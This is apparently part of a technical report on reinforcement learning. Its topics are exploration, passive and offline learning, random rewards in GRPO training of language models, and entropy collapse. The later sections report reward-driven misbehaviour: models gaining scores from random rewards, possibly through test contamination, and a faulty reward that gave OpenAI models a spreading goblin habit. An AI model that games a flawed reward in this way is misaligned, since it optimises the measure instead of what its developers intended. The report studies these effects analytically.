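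Updates that cover the whole chain avoid this trap. Moving on is clearly better in the last state before the end, so the policy improves there first. That raises the value of moving on from the previous state, and the improvement spreads back to the start.

With exact action values, on-policy updates failed on a chain of 15 states even when β was only 0.1. When half of the update weight was spread uniformly over all states, the policy quickly became optimal on a chain of 25 states with β at 0.95. Because the learners had exact action values, missing evidence about rewards can't explain the on-policy failure, which came entirely from where they applied their updates.

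An ordinary learner doesn't know the action values, so it also has to gather evidence about them. Laroche and Tachet des Combes train one policy, Dr Jekyll, only to exploit and another, Mr Hyde, only to explore. At the start of each episode, the algorithm picks one to control the agent throughout, so exploration can continue for many steps in a row. In their experiments with small problems, Hyde's reward is 1/√n for an action that the agent has taken n times in the same state, which steers it toward the least familiar states and actions. Each policy fills its own replay buffer, and Jekyll learns from a mixture of the two. Jekyll's update sums the estimated values of all actions in a state, so it needs no importance weights.

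On a chain of ten states with β at 0.8, every version of this algorithm found the best policy. On-policy learners failed with or without a bonus for varied choices, but one with a strong UCB-style bonus succeeded. On randomly generated problems, which the other methods handled easily, that same UCB-style bonus made the learner explore too much. Jekyll avoids this trade-off because its objective doesn't include the exploration bonus.

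A version with neural networks learned to find a goal in a 15 × 15 grid divided into four rooms. It reached the maximum score, while two standard algorithms did not, even with a similar bonus for novelty. When the agent never started in the room with the goal, some of the ten runs took noticeably longer. Laroche and Tachet des Combes describe this as a proof of concept. Their theory doesn't cover neural networks, and the method still depends on Hyde reaching every part of the environment, which is difficult in large ones.

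### Learning from another agent's mistakes

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) tests whether an agent can learn everything from data gathered elsewhere, rather than only be corrected by it. Its experiment is modeled on one from 1963, in which the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals together so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

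Ostrovski and colleagues paired two copies of a DQN-type agent, one active and one passive, on 57 Atari games. Only the active agent played, and both agents trained on the same batches of its experience in the same order. Their networks differed only in their random starting weights. The active agents learned to play, but the passive ones generally did much worse.

The two agents gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions agreed less because the shared data did little to constrain them. After 100 million steps, the agents disagreed about the best action in more than 75 percent of situations on average.

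An active learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them, as the diner would have done after a lucky first meal, but it leaves its underestimates uncorrected. A passive learner, which trains on the active agent's data, leaves both kinds of error uncorrected. If it overrates an action that the active agent has no reason to try, the estimate stays too high. These overestimates are harmful because when the passive agent finally plays, it picks the actions it rates highest, including the ones it overrates most.

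Several variations support this explanation:

- *Own experience.* When 10 to 20 percent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially. With an even mixture it disappeared.
- *More exploration.* When the active agent took more random actions, the passive one did better relative to it. Making the game itself more random did not help, since this added no new actions to the data.
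- *More training.* Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it wasn't merely learning more slowly.
- *Wider networks.* On simple control tasks, the gap was smaller for networks with more units in each layer, which are under less pressure to treat different actions alike.

In one variation, Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, froze its policy and made an identical copy. They then kept training the copy on data from the frozen policy. Although the copy started with near-optimal weights and the data came from the same policy it started with, its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. The data had too little information about actions the frozen policy rarely took, so the copy's value estimates for those actions drifted.

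This also happened when the copy learned to predict the returns of the frozen policy without using its own estimates as targets. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore blame the combination of narrow data and a network that generalizes too freely. A learner with a separate table entry for every action could avoid the problem if it had enough data.

More recent agents have the same difficulty. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience generated by that model. Across 31 simulated robot and game tasks, agents that trained only on an active agent's data generally did worse than the active agent, even though a learned model should in principle be less tied to any one policy.

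In one maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The median cell on its final route appeared 650 times in the training data, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for two passive agents, so those two had wandered into parts of the maze that the data barely covered. Their models made poor predictions there, which led to bad actions and then to even less familiar places. Replacing the passive agents' models with one equivalent to the active agent's did not fully solve the problem, so their policies must also have contributed.

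Expert demonstrations alone weren't enough for high performance. Adding exploration data helped, and Chen and colleagues recommend collecting some alongside any demonstrations. One agent matched the active agent's performance after new interactions equal to only 6 percent of its original dataset. These tests used three random seeds per task, so the average across tasks is more reliable than the result for any single task.

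### Why caution preserves an old avoidance

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset without any new trials, so it can't correct overestimates through practice and has to deal with them in some other way. Otherwise, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains, Q-learning may choose an action that is missing from the data just because its random starting value was high.

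The standard remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimate of an action when there is little data on it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) gives a simple rule for bandits. Each arm gets the score

average reward − √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

where K is the number of arms, n is the number of times the log contains the arm, and δ is a small error probability. An arm that is missing from the log gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1. The learner then commits to the arm with the highest score.

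Suppose the log contains 1,000 pulls of A with an average reward of 0.4, and δ is 0.05. A's score is 0.35. B's score depends on how often the earlier policy tried it:

| B's record in the log | Average | Penalty | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls | 0 | 1 | −1 | A |
| 1 pull, no rewards | 0 | 1.48 | −1.48 | A |
| 10 pulls, 8 rewards | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.33 | A |
| 15 pulls, 12 rewards | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.42 | B |

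The row with one failed pull is the record of the greedy learner that got stuck on A. A pessimistic learner trained on this record also chooses A, and more training on the same data won't change its choice. UCB1's bonus for B would grow until the learner tried B again, but the pessimistic learner's penalty on B stays the same because no new data arrives. If the log had included B in 5 percent of 1,280 rounds, those 64 or so pulls would have given B a score of about 0.6, and even a pessimistic learner would have chosen it.

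This caution is reasonable when the log is fixed. Optimism is useful when the learner can test its estimates by acting, but as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an offline learner would end up committed to actions that the data barely covers. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that, for a class of problems with linear structure, no method can do much better than a pessimistic one on the same dataset.

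Pessimism also works with narrower data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that methods without it need data covering every policy under consideration, whereas a pessimistic learner can do about as well as any single policy that the data covers. In the bandit, the guarantee for always pulling B depends on 1 divided by B's share of the log, which is 20 if the share is 5 percent and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover actions that the earlier policy never took.

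*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes whether pessimism is always the better choice as an open question, but notes that pessimism does better when the data often includes good arms. The log of a learner stuck on a bad arm rarely includes good ones.

With neural networks, pessimism can also protect less than it seems to. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, adds a training term that keeps value estimates low. *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025) points out that such methods give conservative estimates only for situations in the dataset. In other situations, the network may keep its arbitrary initial values. When an agent trained offline starts learning online, it can then drift toward unfamiliar actions that it overrates, and its performance drops.

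The same paper tested a stronger form of caution, which used several networks to assign low values to unfamiliar situations as well. This could prevent the drop, but it often kept the agent from learning anything new. Some unfamiliar actions were worth trying, and the agent could not find out which ones while it rated all of them poorly.

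## Language models rewarded at random or by accident

Nearly every learner discussed in this report since Skinner's pigeons has received rewards that depended on what it did. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded language models at random for their answers to mathematics problems, and some of the models got better at mathematics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that depended on behavior in a way nobody had intended, and that left several of the company's models with a habit of mentioning goblins.

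### Verifiable rewards and group averages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which is called pretraining, and often use reinforcement learning afterwards.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each response, for example by comparing its final answer with a known one. A correct response gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a popular method for learning from these rewards. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response i gets an advantage

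A(i) = (r(i) − r̄) / S

where r(i) is its reward, and r̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of four responses are correct, they get +1 and the other two get −1. If only one is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. The update makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely. It can't tell which steps in a solution were good ones.

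Subtracting r̄ works much like the mean-reward baseline for bandits. When every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the model.

### Better mathematics from coin tosses

Shao and colleagues mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Before their training it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. They trained copies of it with GRPO, using 16 responses per question and a different reward for each copy:

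| What earned a reward in training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

The model improved about as much when each response had a 70, 30 or 0.1 percent chance of a reward as with a 50 percent chance, though it took longer at some of these probabilities. At 0.1 percent, only about one group in 60 contains a reward. When the chance was zero, the model did not change.

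Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American school math competition, it gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 problems, which appeared after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

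Shao and colleagues examined how the model's answers had changed. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65 percent of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28 percent without. During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose as high as 95.6 percent.

If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of response, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59 percent. That increase is roughly half of the actual gain, so the model must have improved in other ways too, perhaps by repeating itself less.

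Prompting alone brought out much of this ability. When the researchers made the model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose to 64.4 percent. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed gain in reasoning from reinforcement learning should at least exceed what ordinary prompting achieves, and by that standard the rewards assigned by coin toss added little.

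OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 percent of its responses, although it was right 21 percent of the time with code and 40 percent without. Rewards for correct answers reduced its use of code, but random rewards did not. If responses were independent, 28 percent of groups of 16 would include at least one response without code, so some groups would still provide evidence that code lowered accuracy. Random rewards could not make use of this evidence because they do not depend on whether an answer is correct.

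### Why random rewards cancel on average

Suppose a fair coin decides whether each of four responses gets a reward of 1 or 0. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 are equally likely and reverse every advantage. Each possible update therefore has an equally likely opposite, so the average update is zero.

The same holds for an unfair coin. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. Since the coin flips don't depend on what the responses contain, every response has the same expected advantage, which must be zero.

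If rewards are random and 12 of 16 responses are correct, most of the rewarded responses are probably correct, but so are most of the penalized ones. The model's improvement therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded responses being correct.

Individual runs can change even when the average change is zero. In the two-action model of Skinner's pigeons, the average probability of turning stayed constant while each bird drifted toward one act. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) analyze a similar two-action choice under a simplified form of GRPO with random rewards. If the probability of one action is between 0.176 and 0.824, the policy becomes more decided on average, as the pigeon does. Outside that range, it becomes less decided on average, so random rewards alone need not turn a strong preference into a certainty.

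### How clipping might favor likely answers

GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of responses. In Shao and colleagues' experiments it made eight. After the first, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, so GRPO limits how far each token's probability can usefully move. Let ρ be the token's new probability divided by its old one. GRPO maximizes

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

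where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If A is positive and ρ is already above 1.2, raising the probability further has no benefit, so the update stops pushing it up. If A is negative and ρ is below 0.8, the update stops pushing it down.

With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel while ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping removes the upward pushes above 1.2 and the downward pushes below 0.8, so it tends to return the token to its old probability.

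Shao and colleagues argue that this effect favors tokens that were already likely. Clipping pushes a token's probability down only after it exceeds 1.2 times its old value. A token with an old probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02, which is impossible, while one that starts at 0.02 only has to pass 0.024. Over many updates, it would then be hard for unlikely tokens to become more likely, and the model would increasingly do what it already did most often, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code.

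This example treats each token separately, but their probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, with old probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15. If the likely one rises above 0.88, the other falls below its lower limit of 0.12, and clipping pushes it back up. If the likely one falls below 0.82, the other rises above its upper limit of 0.18, and clipping pushes it back down. Near the starting point, clipping therefore resists movement in both directions and doesn't clearly favor either token.

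More direct evidence comes from experiments in which Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, either by switching it off in the code or by changing one of two batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update. With clipping, random rewards increased the use of code and raised the score by about 21 points, but the researchers found no reliable improvement in 650 steps without it.

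But some runs without clipping reached high scores, and others got worse. The changes in batch size also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which could by itself have slowed any improvement. The original paper presented the clipping explanation as a conjecture. In a revised abstract from February 2026, Shao and colleagues state it more firmly and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

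### The case against clipping

Chen and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs with clipping sometimes got worse, while those without it often improved. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens.

They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't be a meaningful source of learning. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because it considers only the typical size of the two signals. Under random rewards, the unclipped part keeps changing direction and averages out, whereas a consistent bias adds up. If the ratio were exactly 17 and every correction pushed the same way, the bias would match the noise after about 17², or 289, independent responses. A single batch in Shao and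 colleagues' experiments had 1,024. The true ratio could be much larger than 17, and the corrections may not all agree, so this calculation doesn't establish that clipping explains the learning either. The conflicting training runs are the stronger objection to that explanation.

Chen and colleagues think clipping mainly lowers policy entropy, making the model's choices less varied. In their experiments, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and scores could improve in either case.

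Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from badly assigned rewards. If n of G responses are correct, they define the damage as the total credit that correct rewards would have given those responses, minus the credit they actually get. Credit here means reward minus the group average. With random rewards, the expected damage is

n × (G − n) / G

For 16 responses, this is 4 when eight are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are correct. But correct rewards would have given exactly n × (G − n)/G in credit, so the correct responses are left with an average credit of zero, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why a strong model trains more steadily, but not why its score rises.

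Their experiments show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen's mathematics models. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, also improved with random rewards. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as its updates grew uncontrollably. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains.

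Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given 60 percent of each one, while Llama3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8 percent. On a benchmark free of such contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards shift the model from reasoning toward retrieving stored answers. This fits the small gains on the 2025 competition problems, but it explains why an unrelated prompt helps so much only if prompts can also trigger retrieval.

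*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Prompts may matter a great deal, since Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before training depended heavily on the prompt.

### Random rewards as a test of what a model can nearly do

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to study how a model's abilities develop. They trained copies of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, on newly generated arithmetic problems. Some copies got correct rewards and others got random ones.

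A copy from early in pretraining barely improved with either correct or random rewards. A copy from the end of pretraining started at 2.5 percent accuracy. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. The next copy came from early in mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected text, including similar arithmetic problems. It started at 13.5 percent, and random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

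The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight ended between 59 and 77.5 percent and account for most of the gain. Across 12 copies from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. The best runs are also a poor guide to the expected effect of random rewards, because identifying them requires the correct answers.

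Because the problems were new, the model could not have memorized their answers, although it may well have learned the methods. Mao and colleagues therefore doubt that contamination explains every gain. They also tested Chen and colleagues' explanation by training two copies on identical responses with identical random rewards. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from early mid-training:

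| Which copy wrote the responses | Average gain of the earlier copy | Average gain of the later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

In each row, both copies learned from the same number of wrongly rewarded responses, but the later copy gained more. The difference must therefore come partly from the model itself, not only from the quality of the responses.

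In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one of 32 runs improved from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23 percent. Neither version contained a problem the model could have solved, so the gain did not come from rewarding correct solutions. The instruction presumably prompted the model to write as if it were solving a problem, and some runs happened to reinforce a useful way of doing so.

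A plausible but incomplete explanation is that pretraining gives the model several ways of answering, some much better than the one it normally uses, and random updates sometimes shift it toward a better one. This does not explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved so regularly in Shao and colleagues' experiments, because random drift alone should also have made it worse in many runs. Clipping may push the updates toward better ways of answering, but the conflicting results leave that uncertain.

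### How this differs from Skinner's cage

Skinner's pigeons and these models were both rewarded regardless of what they did, but the pigeons' food came at fixed intervals. The pigeon in the two-action model learns from such a constant reward, whereas GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's average reward. Random rewards affect GRPO only because they vary within a group.

The models also started with many behaviors learned in pretraining, and comparing several copies of a model can help separate these shared tendencies from accidents. Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first used code more often under every reward that Shao and colleagues tracked. Under correct rewards, its use of code later fell to about 47 percent of responses, below where it started, but the initial increase suggests a shared tendency, like the pecking of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds. Mao and colleagues' runs started from the same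 copy and ended far apart, as one would expect from accidental reinforcement.

Writing code had no effect on the random reward, so a model that writes more of it because of chance rewards is behaving superstitiously. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing more code happened to help on the test. OLMo2-7B-SFT already had a habit of writing code, which hurt its performance, and random rewards did not favor removing the habit. Neither policy was self-confirming under random rewards, because no other policy could have earned more.

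### The goblin habit

OpenAI first investigated ChatGPT's mentions of goblins in November 2025, after users complained that its new model, GPT-5.1, was strangely overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Since the model's launch, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and mentions of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI doesn't give the absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

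The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time it could be linked to one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and not take itself too seriously. It produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instruction explains some of the playfulness, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

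Even a small difference in score can matter if a method compares responses within a group. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm it used, but GRPO shows how this could happen. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose six responses score 0.70 and two that mention a goblin score 0.71. The standard deviation is only 0.0043, so the goblin responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the goblin responses had scored 0.80, so when nothing else separates the responses, a slight preference in the scoring has as much effect as a strong one.

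The goblins differ from a pigeon's ritual because the reward did depend on the behavior, so mentioning more goblins was correct by the measure the model was trained on. Training also provided evidence about the alternative, since the audit found responses to the same tasks without any creatures. More exploration would not have helped, because those responses would have received lower rewards again, so people had to find the error in the reward.

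### How the goblins spread and stayed

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as creature mentions increased with that personality during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate had tripled from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 with Nerdy, it might have tripled from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 elsewhere. OpenAI attributes this to transfer. Both kinds of response come from the same network, so an update that strengthens a habit in one context can strengthen it in others, even if it isn't rewarded there.

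OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Playful responses earn rewards, and because some of them mention goblins, the model learns to mention goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts. Training on these examples makes a model mention goblins even more readily. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as similar verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

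In this loop, a biased reward is needed to make a habit more common, but not to keep it at the same level. Suppose 1 percent of responses mention goblins, and a response that mentions them is 1.5 times as likely to be selected as a training example as one that doesn't. If each new model reproduces the frequencies in its examples, the odds that a response mentions goblins grow by a factor of 1.5 each round. After five rounds, 7.1 percent of responses mention them. If selection then becomes neutral, the expected share stays at 7.1 percent.

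Supervised fine-tuning has no baseline to cancel what all the examples share. If every example mentioned a goblin, GRPO would cancel any reward they all earned for it by subtracting the group average, but supervised fine-tuning would still teach the model to mention goblins. The actual fine-tuning examples came from models that already had this habit, so training on them passed it on.

Real training data also includes text written by people, which would dilute the effect. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's data came from earlier models, or how much recycling contributed to the goblins compared with the reward.

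GPT-5.5's behavior doesn't show whether the goblin habit sustained itself after its reward was gone. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 fell. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may still have been active during part of its training. To separate the effects of the reward and the recycled examples, OpenAI would have to remove either one while keeping the other. Its account describes both removing the reward and filtering creature words from the training data.

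The account comes from the company itself and doesn't include the reward or the underlying data, so outsiders can't check the explanation. The concentration in Nerdy responses and the direct comparison of scores are convincing evidence that a faulty reward started the behavior, but the evidence for the later steps is weaker.

Employees immediately noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back. Such an instruction changes what the model writes while the instruction is present, but leaves the trained preference in place.

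## Loss of exploration when language models are trained on their own answers

The goblin habit grew because a faulty reward favored it, but a language model can also become repetitive under a correct reward. Training makes rewarded answers more likely, so the model samples the alternatives less often and learns less about them. Researchers call this loss of variety "entropy collapse" when it is rapid, and they disagree about how much harm it does.

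### Policy entropy

Suppose a model answers a question in one of two ways, with probabilities p and 1 − p. Its policy entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely, 0.33 when one has a probability of 90 percent, and 0.056 when one has a probability of 99 percent. It is zero when the model always gives the same answer.

A language model makes a choice like this at every token, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, define the model's policy entropy as the entropy of each next-token choice, averaged over the model's responses. Entropy varies widely between tokens. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, only about 20 percent of tokens have high entropy, and these act as forks where the reasoning can go in different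 directions.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They took no steps to protect entropy, and it fell sharply at first, then kept falling toward zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the improvement in test scores. The test score R closely followed the curve

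R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. The curve implies a ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of several Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

The close fit doesn't prove that the loss of entropy causes scores to level off. Entropy and scores both change quickly at first and slowly later, so a simple curve could relate them even if something else limits the scores. Cui and colleagues also note that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models or with off-policy data.

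In Xu and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. This happened whether GRPO made eight updates from each batch of responses or only one. Clipping has no effect with only one update per batch, so it can't be the main cause of the collapse.

### Why entropy usually falls

Cui and colleagues derive an approximate relation for a softmax policy with a separate logit for each answer. If π(a) is the probability of answer a, A(a) is its advantage and η is the learning rate, one small policy-gradient update changes entropy by

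ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when the model's more likely answers are also the better ones, and rises when its rare answers are better.

Suppose the model gives answer X 90 percent of the time and answer Y 10 percent of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward:

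| Correct answer | Advantage of X | Advantage of Y | Covariance | Expected change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.036 | −0.036η |
| Y | −0.1 | +0.9 | −0.036 | +0.036η |

In the first row, the model's growing certainty is justified. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive and was higher on easier questions, where the model's preferred answers were more often correct. Falling entropy can therefore be a sign of learning.

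The second row shows that a correct reward can also restore variety, but only if the model samples Y. *STARE* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this correction weakens. Reinforcing a common token lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. Discouraging them has the opposite effects. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and most tokens in a successful response are common, so the updates that lower entropy usually outweigh those that raise it. As entropy falls, the model samples rare tokens less often, leaving fewer updates that could raise entropy again.

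### What a group of eight can miss

Suppose only one approach solves a question, and it succeeds whenever the model tries it. If the model tries it with probability q, the chance that a GRPO group of eight responses includes it is 1 − (1 − q)⁸:

| How often the model tries the approach | Groups of 8 that include it | Groups of 64 that include it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
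| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

The remaining groups contain only failures, so the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the first success takes about 125 groups on average, or about 125 passes through the training data if the question comes up once per pass.

A single success in a group with seven failures has a large effect, because its advantage is +2.65 while each failure gets −0.38. But the success is hard to produce, and any training that makes the approach rarer lengthens the wait for one.

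The same thing happens when the model nearly always succeeds. If it answers a question correctly 99 percent of the time, all eight responses are correct in 92 percent of groups. One of them might use a method that would also work on harder questions, but it gets the same reward as the other seven, so the reward does nothing to keep the model from losing that method.

A model is less likely to lose an approach that helps with many questions than one that helps with only one. In one set of experiments, Cui and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 256 questions per batch, or 2,048 responses in all. A general method that the model tries 0.1 percent of the time would appear about twice in each batch. A trick that works for only one question has eight chances to appear when that question comes up.

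Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a small language model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. For a two-way choice, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 4.7 to 1.3 percent. The model's responses grew more alike, so their rewards did too, and learning stalled. The run didn't crash, and Verma warns that the reward in such a run can look normal. His graph interpolates between the logged values, so it doesn't show whether the decline was steady.

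### When the majority decides what is correct

In self-consistency training, the model answers a question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. This requires no answer key and can work well, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Shao and colleagues' experiments. But if the most common answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistake.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyze how this happens on a single question. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, so each answer's reward equals its own probability:

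| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.12 |
| B, correct | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.08 |
| C, wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.18 |

The average reward is 0.38, so training makes A more likely and B less likely. This raises A's reward further, and the correct answer may soon stop appearing in the samples.

An exploration term can oppose this by pulling every answer toward the same probability. Let c be its strength and n the number of possible answers. Hwang and Hwang find three ranges, given here for ten answers:

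- *Below 1/n, or 0.1.* The answer that was most common at the start almost always takes over.
- *Between 0.1 and n/(4(n − 1)), or 0.28.* The result depends on the starting probabilities. If one answer leads with 20 percent and the others are equal, preventing a takeover requires a c above 0.18. If it leads with 30 percent, c must be above 0.23, so it is easier to act early.
- *Above 0.28.* All ten answers become equally likely, whatever the model preferred before.

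In the third range, answers stay varied because the model loses what it had learned. The thresholds also depend on the reward. When a majority vote among 16 samples determines the reward, the two thresholds are 0.36 and 0.77, so a strength that prevents collapse under the simpler reward may be too weak under this one.

Another option is a bonus for rare answers. Suppose the bonus is c times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, and 15 of 16 samples agree. Each majority answer gets a reward of 1 + c × ln(16/15), while the remaining answer gets c × ln 16. The rare answer has the higher reward if c is above 1/ln 15, or about 0.37, which matches Hwang and Hwang's general threshold of 1/ln(G − 1) for groups of G samples.

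That threshold applies if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the bonus is added afterwards, it must be about two to three times as strong. The standard deviation of zeros and ones is at most one half, so dividing by it enlarges the majority reward, but not a bonus added later.

These calculations treat one question in isolation and use average updates. Hwang and Hwang also tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the MATH-500 problems and found thresholds close to the predicted ones. Adding the bonus before the division prevented collapse and made the model more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, but it lowered accuracy on a single attempt.

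Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes how they rank by probability. It can keep the correct answer among the samples, where a separate checker might find it, but it can't turn a minority answer into the majority. Once a model has collapsed onto a wrong answer, that answer gets full reward and a correct one would get none, so the correction has to come from outside the reward, as with the goblins.

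### Entropy bonuses and looser clipping

The most direct remedy is to reward entropy. Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients for this reward. Values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better test results than other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also stabilized entropy but lowered performance.

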